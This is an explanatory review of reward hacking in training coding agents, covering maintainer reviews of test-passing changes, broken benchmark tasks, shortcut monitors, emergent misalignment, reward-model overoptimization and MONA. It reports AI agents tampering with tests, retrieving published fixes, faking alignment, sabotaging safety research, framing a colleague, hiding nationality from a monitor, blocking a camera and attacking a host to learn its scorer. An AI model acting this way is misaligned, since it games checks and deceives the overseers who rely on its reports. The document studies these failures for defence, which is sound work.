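Real training is less extreme, because the model also gets better at honest work, which shrinks the factor. The model also has to find the shortcut by chance before training can reinforce it. But a more capable model can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, so a verifier or reward model that worked early in training may fail later.

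### What maintainers would merge

METR studied how much test-passing work is good enough to use by asking maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. In the study, from March 2026, four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. The agents ran on five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and worked on 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, and they weren't told who or what had written it.

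Such decisions vary between reviewers, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's merge rate by this human baseline, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Even allowing for noise in the reviews, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

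They rejected changes that failed to solve the problem, broke other code or were badly written by the project's standards. According to The Decoder, a considerable share of the rejections were for basic functional errors rather than style.

The complaints also changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found that more of its test-passing changes didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality.

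METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent submitted its work once and never saw the review, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR expects that better instructions or feedback could resolve many of the maintainers' objections. The maintainers also couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks. Newer models may do better.

The lack of revision matters less for training on test results. A change earns its reward when it passes the tests, before any maintainer has commented, so every rejected change that passed would have earned full reward.

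The choice of verifier also greatly affects estimated time horizons. From the same attempts, METR estimates a 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are imprecise because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them its most robust finding on horizons.

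### Unfair tests and remembered answers

METR studied mainly attempts that passed, while OpenAI looked for faults in tasks that models failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

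In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. For example, one test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one of these problems, the tests check three repairs, but the description includes only one of them.

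The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. METR had checked 27 problems for wrongly rejected solutions and found only one problem where this happened. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are more common among those.

Some models passed unfair tests because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then probed models from three companies and found that, for some problems, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

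With both faults present, an agent that works carefully from the description fails, while one that remembers the published fix passes. Cutting off the agent's internet access wouldn't help, because that fix is already in its weights.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other tasks.

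The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

Leading models raised their score on SWE-bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated detail, remembered the answer or submitted an incomplete fix that still passed the tests.

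OpenAI says many of the faults arose because programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion, rather than to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

Selecting better tasks also helps in training. The Qwen team trained a model only on tasks that had passed its quality check. That model did better than one trained on the unfiltered tasks on SWE-bench Pro and on a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. The two models did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

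### A monitor for shortcuts

An agent can still cheat on good tasks after the bad ones are removed. Before training, the Qwen team had closed some obvious loopholes by removing later changes from each project's history, since they might contain the fix, and cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it.

It then reviewed a model's attempts for suspicious behaviour, including tampering with tests, fitting the code to visible tests and looking for published solutions. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed. Attempts that tampered with tests or the evaluation software passed less often, which suggests that closing the loopholes had made this kind of cheating less effective. But the 4.3% of attempts that retrieved parts of an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time.

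These are associations, so they don't measure each shortcut's effect. An agent may tamper only when it is already failing, so a shortcut could improve its chance of passing even if runs that use it have a low pass rate.

The team therefore added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, files opened and network access. The monitor checks the record against a list of suspicious patterns, and training penalizes attempts that match. After each stretch of training, a model reviews recent attempts for new kinds of shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list.

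The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flag ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Clean passes rose by about 20 points, while the total pass rate fell by almost 8. A company comparing the two models by test results alone would have chosen the one that cheated more. In the run without a monitor, clean passes also fell sharply late in training, even though the total pass rate could stay high.

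"Clean" means only that the attempt passed and the monitor raised no flag. The model trained against the monitor could avoid flags by working honestly or by finding shortcuts that the monitor didn't recognize, so some of the apparent gain could come from those shortcuts. The reverse error is also possible, since a flagged attempt may contain a fix that the agent could have found honestly.

People could settle much of this by reading a random sample of clean passes from both models without knowing which model produced each one. Even an honest pass could be one that METR's maintainers would reject.

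### Whether reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one set of tasks may also cheat on others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models to exploit some known weaknesses in the verifiers for coding problems, then tested the models on other weaknesses. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models cheated more on the new weaknesses whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

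More worryingly, learning to cheat on tests may lead a model to misbehave in ways unrelated to tests. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in models that had learned to hack the company's own coding environments. The models went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their training goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

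Outsiders had no access to Anthropic's training environments or model weights, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) attempted the experiment with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describes tests of two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on coding problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, but the models learned to do so anyway. In another, the models first read about 70,000 artificial documents that described the loopholes.

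The cheating was consistent, but the wider misconduct varied between training runs and between tests. In one test, the model plays an assistant at a trading firm and can expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. The smallest Olmo model, trained on the documents, framed the colleague 65% of the time after one training run and 39% after another. The same model gave misaligned answers to general questions about its aims and values less than 10% of the time.

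The larger GPT-OSS model hardly changed in the version with prompts, and neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents alone. The smallest Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when it trained with the loopholes closed, so cheating can't explain all of its misalignment.

The link between cheating and misalignment was clearer in Llama-3.3-70B. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) changed the tests for 103 programming problems to expect wrong answers, so the model had to cheat to pass. The prompt included hints on how to do this. The model's misalignment scores rose as it began to cheat. They didn't rise in training runs where it never learned to cheat, and they stayed low when the researchers closed the loopholes.

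The runs with closed loopholes make it likely that learning to cheat caused the change, since the training was otherwise similar. But the model had received hints, the misconduct took place in invented scenarios, and another model judged it. The experiment shows that the habit can spread, but not how often it does when a model finds shortcuts by itself.

Changing the training prompt can keep reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. This method, called inoculation prompting, seems to work because the model no longer learns to associate reward hacking with breaking rules.

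Teaching the model the same idea beforehand did not reduce misalignment. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, which would have led a developer who asked for its views to expect lower misalignment scores. But after the model learned to cheat, its scores were higher, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the altered prompt.

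Inoculation prompting hasn't worked everywhere. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models almost stopped cheating once the researchers removed the loophole description that every training prompt had included. That experiment measured only cheating, not wider misconduct. Where inoculation works, it only limits the damage, because a model that earns its reward by cheating still isn't learning to write the billing program.

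Evidence from commercial models is harder to interpret. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol, besides cheating at a high rate, sometimes concealed misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Without an otherwise identical model that never learned to cheat, nobody can tell how much of this behaviour came from rewards for cheating in training.

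### Whether verifiers need constant rebuilding

The Qwen team concludes from the monitor and three other kinds of verifier that no fixed reward can keep working as models improve. Developers would therefore have to keep rebuilding their verifiers for as long as they train stronger models. The alternative is to write better tests and isolate the agent from anything that would let it cheat.

There is good evidence that isolation reduces cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs and building data pipelines, and recorded whether they took shortcuts when an honest solution was available. Simple measures, such as removing access to files that agents didn't need, cut the rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

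However, Thaman tested finished models, which couldn't learn from their failed attempts to cheat. A model in training makes thousands of attempts and gets a reward whenever a shortcut works, so it may come to use often a loophole that a finished model rarely finds. The cheating rates of two DeepSeek models fit this concern. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. Both started from the same base model, but their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

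Models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, perhaps because they could no longer find an honest solution. A verifier that seems secure on today's tasks may therefore fail when developers move to longer ones, even if the model stays the same.

The Qwen experiment provides less support for constantly rebuilding the monitor than the team suggests. It compared a model trained with an updated monitor to one trained with no monitor. To show that the updates mattered, the team also needed to test a model trained with the monitor's original list of patterns. That model might have done just as well.

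The most successful shortcut the team found was retrieving existing solutions, which stricter isolation might have prevented, since some tasks still had network access. Xiaomi restricts network access more broadly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training environments whose isolation is meant to keep agents from reaching published fixes. Xiaomi also trains the model on examples meant to discourage cheating, searches environments for loopholes before training, and audits attempts throughout.

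*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) addresses the disagreement more directly. It repairs weaknesses in verifiers automatically while keeping the agents fixed, then tests the repaired verifiers against stronger agents that weren't involved in the repairs. If the verifiers pass these tests, developers can rebuild them less often. But a model that trains against the same verifier for weeks is a greater threat than a stronger agent that is tested against it once.

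Rebuilding a monitor also carries a risk. Each update penalizes the shortcuts that reviewers noticed, so the ones they missed are the most likely to remain. METR raises a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because OpenAI could then detect the problem. If a later model seemed better behaved, METR would worry that it had only learned to evade detection.

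Developers can reduce this risk by leaving some of what they observe unpenalized. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. The Qwen monitor penalizes actions, such as opening a particular file, which are harder to disguise. Developers could also keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to check whether the first still works.

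How often a verifier needs rebuilding probably depends on how precisely people can state the task. For example, Lean's kernel doesn't need a new version for every stronger prover if the formal statement is right and the kernel has no bugs. The Qwen team's claim about every fixed reward is therefore too broad.

Few people can specify software that exactly. Isolation can keep the billing agent away from the expected totals, but it can't add a missing customer to the tests or make the code readable. METR's study suggests that as models pass the tests more often, more of the problems that still make their work unacceptable lie in areas the tests don't cover.

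Someone also has to decide what counts as a shortcut. If the billing agent finds an old program that calculates the same charges and copies its formula, one company may call that cheating and another may call it sensible reuse. The files and commands are identical in both cases, so a monitor can't determine whether the copying is a shortcut without a judgment about what the company wanted.

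## Training on human judgment

To settle questions such as whether copying counts as cheating, the billing company could have its engineers review every attempt, then use their verdicts as the reward. But training needs far more verdicts than the engineers could give.

Suppose training uses 10,000 tasks, the model makes eight attempts at each, and an engineer needs two hours to review an attempt. Going through the tasks once then takes

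$$10{,}000 \times 8 \times 2 = 160{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

That is a year's work for about 80 engineers, and the model would have to wait for their reviews before every update. Developers therefore collect far fewer judgments and use them to train a reward model, which can rate all the other attempts in seconds. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How comparisons become scores

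Raters usually compare two attempts instead of marking each one, since one engineer's 7 may be another's 5. The reward model gives each attempt a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers attempt A to attempt B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one billing program a score of 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that an engineer will prefer the first program 82% of the time. If an engineer prefers the first, training widens the difference a little. If the engineer prefers the second, training narrows the difference, and the correction is about 4.5 times as large because that choice was less expected.

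Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 82%. The difference also reflects how reliably raters notice a flaw, which may have little to do with how much the flaw matters. Suppose 95% of engineers prefer a tidy program to an untidy one. The formula then requires a difference of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. Now suppose one program overcharges some customers, but only one engineer in five notices and the others choose at random. The correct program wins 60% of the comparisons, which gives a difference of only $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly gives tidiness about seven times as much weight as correct charges.

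### Training against the predicted ratings

The next step is to train the agent to earn high scores from the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le K$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is the predicted rating of attempt $y$ at task $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$. $K$ limits this divergence because the reward model learned from the starting model's work, and its predictions become less reliable as the agent's work changes.

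Developers often subtract a penalty for divergence instead of setting a fixed limit. If the penalty is the divergence divided by $b$, ideal training multiplies the starting model's probability of each attempt by $e^{b\hat r}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model writes two programs equally often, and their predicted ratings are 2.0 and 0.5. With $b = 1$, the first becomes 4.5 times as common as the second, and with $b = 4$, about 400 times as common. As $b$ increases, the model concentrates more on whatever has the highest predicted rating, including work that the reward model overrates.

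### When the predicted rating rises and quality falls

Even random errors in the reward model make its predictions too optimistic for the attempts it rates highest. Suppose attempts vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, both normally distributed. If a developer generates eight attempts and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating, that rating is on average 2.0 above the mean, but the attempt's quality is only 1.0 above. With 1,000 attempts, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so the chosen attempt is better, but its rating overstates its quality by more.

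Quality falls when the reward model's errors follow a pattern that the model being trained can exploit. For example, engineers may prefer billing programs with more comments because most programs have too few, and the reward model may learn that more is always better. The model being trained would first add useful comments, then so many that the code would be hard to find, and the predicted rating would keep rising throughout. Researchers call this over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

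Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a reward model standing in for people. They treated its scores as the truth (the "gold" reward) and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. When they trained a language model against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Its gain followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

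where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far from the starting model. If the curve holds that far out, a developer who trains well past the peak ends up with no improvement at all.

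In their experiments, a penalty for divergence raised the predicted rating that the model could reach at a given distance, but didn't measurably improve the gold reward at that distance. Larger language models gained less from the training than smaller ones and over-optimized by about the same amount.

Developers can also train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve described these methods when they measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length, which such training tends to exaggerate, didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

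Collecting more comparisons helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. They trained small reward models on the comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The best true quality that a reward model achieved, at whatever number of answers suited it, grew roughly as

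$$\Delta \propto \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Whichever is smaller sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons gains nothing by letting the model move further. When comparisons are the limit, going from 600 of them to 300,000 increases the formula's value by only 40%. Doubling the number again would add less than 3%.

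The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. A gain proportional to $\ln M$ itself fits the smallest reward models about equally well. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

### Asking the expert again during training

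The analysis by Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover developers who collect new judgments as the model changes. Ye and Benton (2026) tested that approach in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained a model against a reward model, had an expert assess fresh samples of the model's work, updated the reward model with those assessments and continued training. Depending on the version, they made each update after the expert's ratings fell or at regular intervals.

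A stronger language model served as the expert in both tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 assessed them. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI safety experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the plans. Each reward model was a version of the model being trained, so it was about as capable as the model it graded.

For comparison, the researchers trained both models directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 ratings and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each of the other methods achieved and how much each reduced the number of expert ratings.

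| Reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Same grading instructions as the expert, no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Instructions revised after expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer ratings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weights updated on expert feedback, less data | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Weights updated on expert feedback, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

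The revised instructions improved the research plans no more than the original ones did. They did improve the stories, but nearly all the benefit came from the first revision. Updating the reward model's weights worked much better.

The expert's written reasons were more useful than its scores. When the researchers trained a reward model on scores alone, the writer over-optimized within 200 steps of reinforcement learning after every update. A reward model trained on the written reasons alone did as well as one trained on both. A score of 60 could reflect a weak ending or a dull narrator, so scores alone don't show which features the reward model should penalize.

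Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse, so in the version where they revised instructions, they collected 100 expert ratings after every 50 training steps to catch it early. Much of the expert's work therefore went into deciding when to stop training and which instructions to use.

These savings would help the billing company, but review would still take a lot of time. At two hours per attempt, 100,000 ratings would take 200,000 hours. A tenfold saving would leave 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten engineers. It is also unclear whether a 500-step attempt would allow similar savings, since both tasks involved texts of about 1,000 words and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. Ratings from different real experts may also vary more than ratings from a single model.

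### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

All these experiments use a stronger model's verdict as the ground truth, so they can't detect work that fools that model. If people rate the work, a model can increase its reward by improving the work or by making flaws in the work harder to notice.

Wen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can teach models to mislead people without anyone intending it. In one experiment, a model read a long story and a question with two possible answers, then chose an answer and argued for it. In another, a model solved programming problems, and its reward depended on the two easiest tests for each problem. They reported that training made the models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks.

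Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but became suspicious of it, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the story experiment, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues supplied already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

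The code turned out to cut every story to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to determine the answer, so the trained model could seldom tell which answer was right. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story, so it couldn't have rewarded the trained model for being right. Arguing persuasively was almost the only way for the trained model to get a higher reward.

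Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Missing text explains only part of this reversal. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Cutting the stories kept the model from learning to answer correctly, but it can't have caused the original decline by itself. At one point they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which their own test doesn't support.

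They also didn't repeat the original study with human evaluators or retrain the models on programming problems. They found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read.

Wen's team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the reward model, because an engineer with two hours can't retrace 500 steps either. But it is a poor reason to withhold the story from the model that has to answer, because a billing agent has usually read the specification and has more information about its own work than its reviewer does.

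The most relevant experiment for long tasks would give the full story to the model but not to its judge. The model could then learn either to answer correctly or to exploit the judge's ignorance. Neither team reports that experiment.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which buyers' ratings fell once they learned what they had bought, also supports this concern. The reanalysis mainly weakens the claim that Wen and colleagues had shown misleading behavior arising in a normal training setup.

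### Judging steps instead of results

A reviewer who looks only at the finished billing program may miss a bad decision from step 5. People can instead judge each step, which researchers call process supervision. Early work on process supervision for language models used mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers to word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes reward models trained on human labels for each step.

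Mathematics suits this method because a reader can often check whether one line follows from the last without knowing how the solution ends. To judge a step in programming, a reviewer may have to foresee how the rest of the program will use the data. For example, the decision to store only each customer's current subscription looks harmless until someone considers customers who switch.

Judging every step also takes more time. In the example with 80,000 attempts of 500 steps each, one minute per step would take about 667,000 hours, four times as long as reviewing the finished attempts. Developers would also need a reward model for the steps, and the agent could over-optimize against it.

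Jia and colleagues proved that, when the rewards are correct, a learner can in principle learn nearly as much from outcomes as from the same amount of data with step rewards. But the case for human judgment of steps is strongest when the final reward is wrong and the agent can influence it, so the theorem doesn't settle which to use here.

### Rewarding foresight and ignoring what happens next

Suppose the billing agent writes tests, either thorough or trivial, and then a program that has to pass them. A reviewer who checks only that the tests are correct gives both kinds a reward of 0.8. The program then gets 0.5 if the tests are thorough, because it fails some of them, and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, for a total of 1.3 with thorough tests and 1.8 with trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests.

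Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop the later reward from influencing the earlier step. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes its current reward plus all later ones:

$$r_i(a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} r_j\right]$$

Under MONA it learns to maximize only

$$r^I_i(a_i) + r^A_i(a_i)$$

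where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In the billing example, trivial and thorough tests now both earn 0.8, so nothing pushes the agent towards trivial ones. If the overseer also approves of tests that cover more cases, thorough tests earn more.

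The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer can reward the first step of a plan that looks good. But the agent learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tested nearly this situation with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote tests and then code for simple programming problems. A model graded whether the tests were correct but ignored how much they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on good tests it had not seen. The researchers had prompted the agent to start as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, so the size of the difference may not carry over to normal training.

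In a second experiment, the agent had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

The agent with ordinary training learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's decisions changed. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as an agent could without that information.

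The monitor probably didn't cause the ordinary agent to hide the nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. They suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

Both experiments gave the two training methods the same rewards, so the results depend on whether a later reward can reinforce an earlier step. Each experiment had only two steps. To test longer sequences, the researchers used a small grid, monitored by a camera, in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent trained to look far ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box for another reward. A MONA agent with good approval pushed in one box, as intended.

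### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary, because summaries that led to better decisions received higher approval.

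This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' proposal to address misleading chatbots by collecting ratings after people know the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback in hindsight still allows hacks that span several steps. Hindsight helps when the agent can influence what the rater believes but not the outcome, as with the television whose resolution was fixed before the conversation began. If the agent can influence the evidence of the outcome, for example by writing its own tests or blocking a camera, judging the step beforehand is safer.

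MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. The agent in the programming experiment could still have written code that returned the expected answers to its tests, or described a step misleadingly so that the overseer approved it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and combining MONA with other ways of catching such cheating.

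The approval also has to be good enough to teach the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval in the camera experiment with the predictions of trained classifiers. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original work used about a million, so it may have learned too little. An agent that rarely completes anything has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

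### What foresight costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer would reject in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Silver and Sutton make the same objection to rewards based on people's predictions. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect most reward hacking.

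The drawback may be much greater on long tasks, even when the best strategy isn't surprising. Suppose that at step 300 the billing agent proposes to restructure the customer records. Whether that is sensible depends on what the agent found in the first 299 steps. An overseer who hasn't followed the work has to distinguish this proposal from many others that sound just as reasonable, because the agent learns to propose whatever gets approval. To do that reliably, the overseer might have to repeat much of the agent's work.

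An agent's questions are hard for an overseer to judge. Suppose the agent proposes to ask the accountants which day counts as a customer's last. The question is worth asking only if the agent doesn't already know the answer. The overseer can't tell whether it does, so they approve questions that seem useful to them, and the agent has no reason to ask the ones that would resolve its own doubts.

A model may also reason at length before it proposes a single step. That reasoning could include plans for later steps, even though MONA controls which steps earn reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive, and that a model could still pursue a multi-step hack for reasons its training didn't directly reward.

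Two measures could partly offset the agent's loss of usefulness. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one, and an overseer could hire a research team or use a prediction market to assess difficult steps. A developer could also let each reward influence a few earlier steps as well as the current one. In the camera experiment, extending rewards over more steps compensated for poor approval, but extending them too far brought the cheating back. Nobody knows where that limit lies for a real project, or whether any setting would make the agent both useful and safe, and experiments on two-step tasks and a small grid can't settle either question.

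### Learning from users' replies

People who use an agent review its work anyway, so developers can get human judgments without paying for separate reviews. The Qwen team took such judgments from trajectories it had collected from its company's engineers. A model, Qwen-Plus, produced the labels by treating each of the engineers' replies as a judgment of the assistant's preceding work.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that users want such different things that a reward model trained on the replies would lose much of the detail, and that a stronger agent would exploit the gaps. So the team trained its coding model directly on the recorded work, in three ways.

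The simplest method was to imitate all the work equally, which scored 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The second method gave praised work slightly more weight and criticized work slightly less, which raised the score by one point. Stronger corrections made the results worse. When the team ignored criticized work entirely, the average score on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. An engineer may reject an answer because of one wrong command, even though the rest of the work can still be worth learning from.

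The third method, Span-KTO, makes the model less likely to repeat criticized work instead of merely imitating it less. It divides a trajectory into spans, each containing the assistant's response to one request, and compares the model under training with a frozen copy of the original. For a span $S$, it calculates

$$r_\theta(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}$$

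where $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to each token, given everything before it. If the trained model makes each of 100 tokens 1% more likely, the sum is about 1. Training raises this sum for praised spans and lowers it for criticized ones. The effect levels off as the sum moves far from the average, which keeps any one span from dominating. The model imitates work that received no clear verdict in the ordinary way.

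Span-KTO scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 5.6 points more than plain imitation. On the company's own coding benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. A model judge also found that the agent wasted less effort and communicated better on the problems it failed to solve.

The gain shows that the labels contained useful information, but some of that information may have come from Qwen-Plus rather than the engineers. Qwen-Plus read the assistant's work as well as the engineers' replies, so it may have recognized mistakes without them. Having it label the same work without the replies would show how much the engineers contributed.

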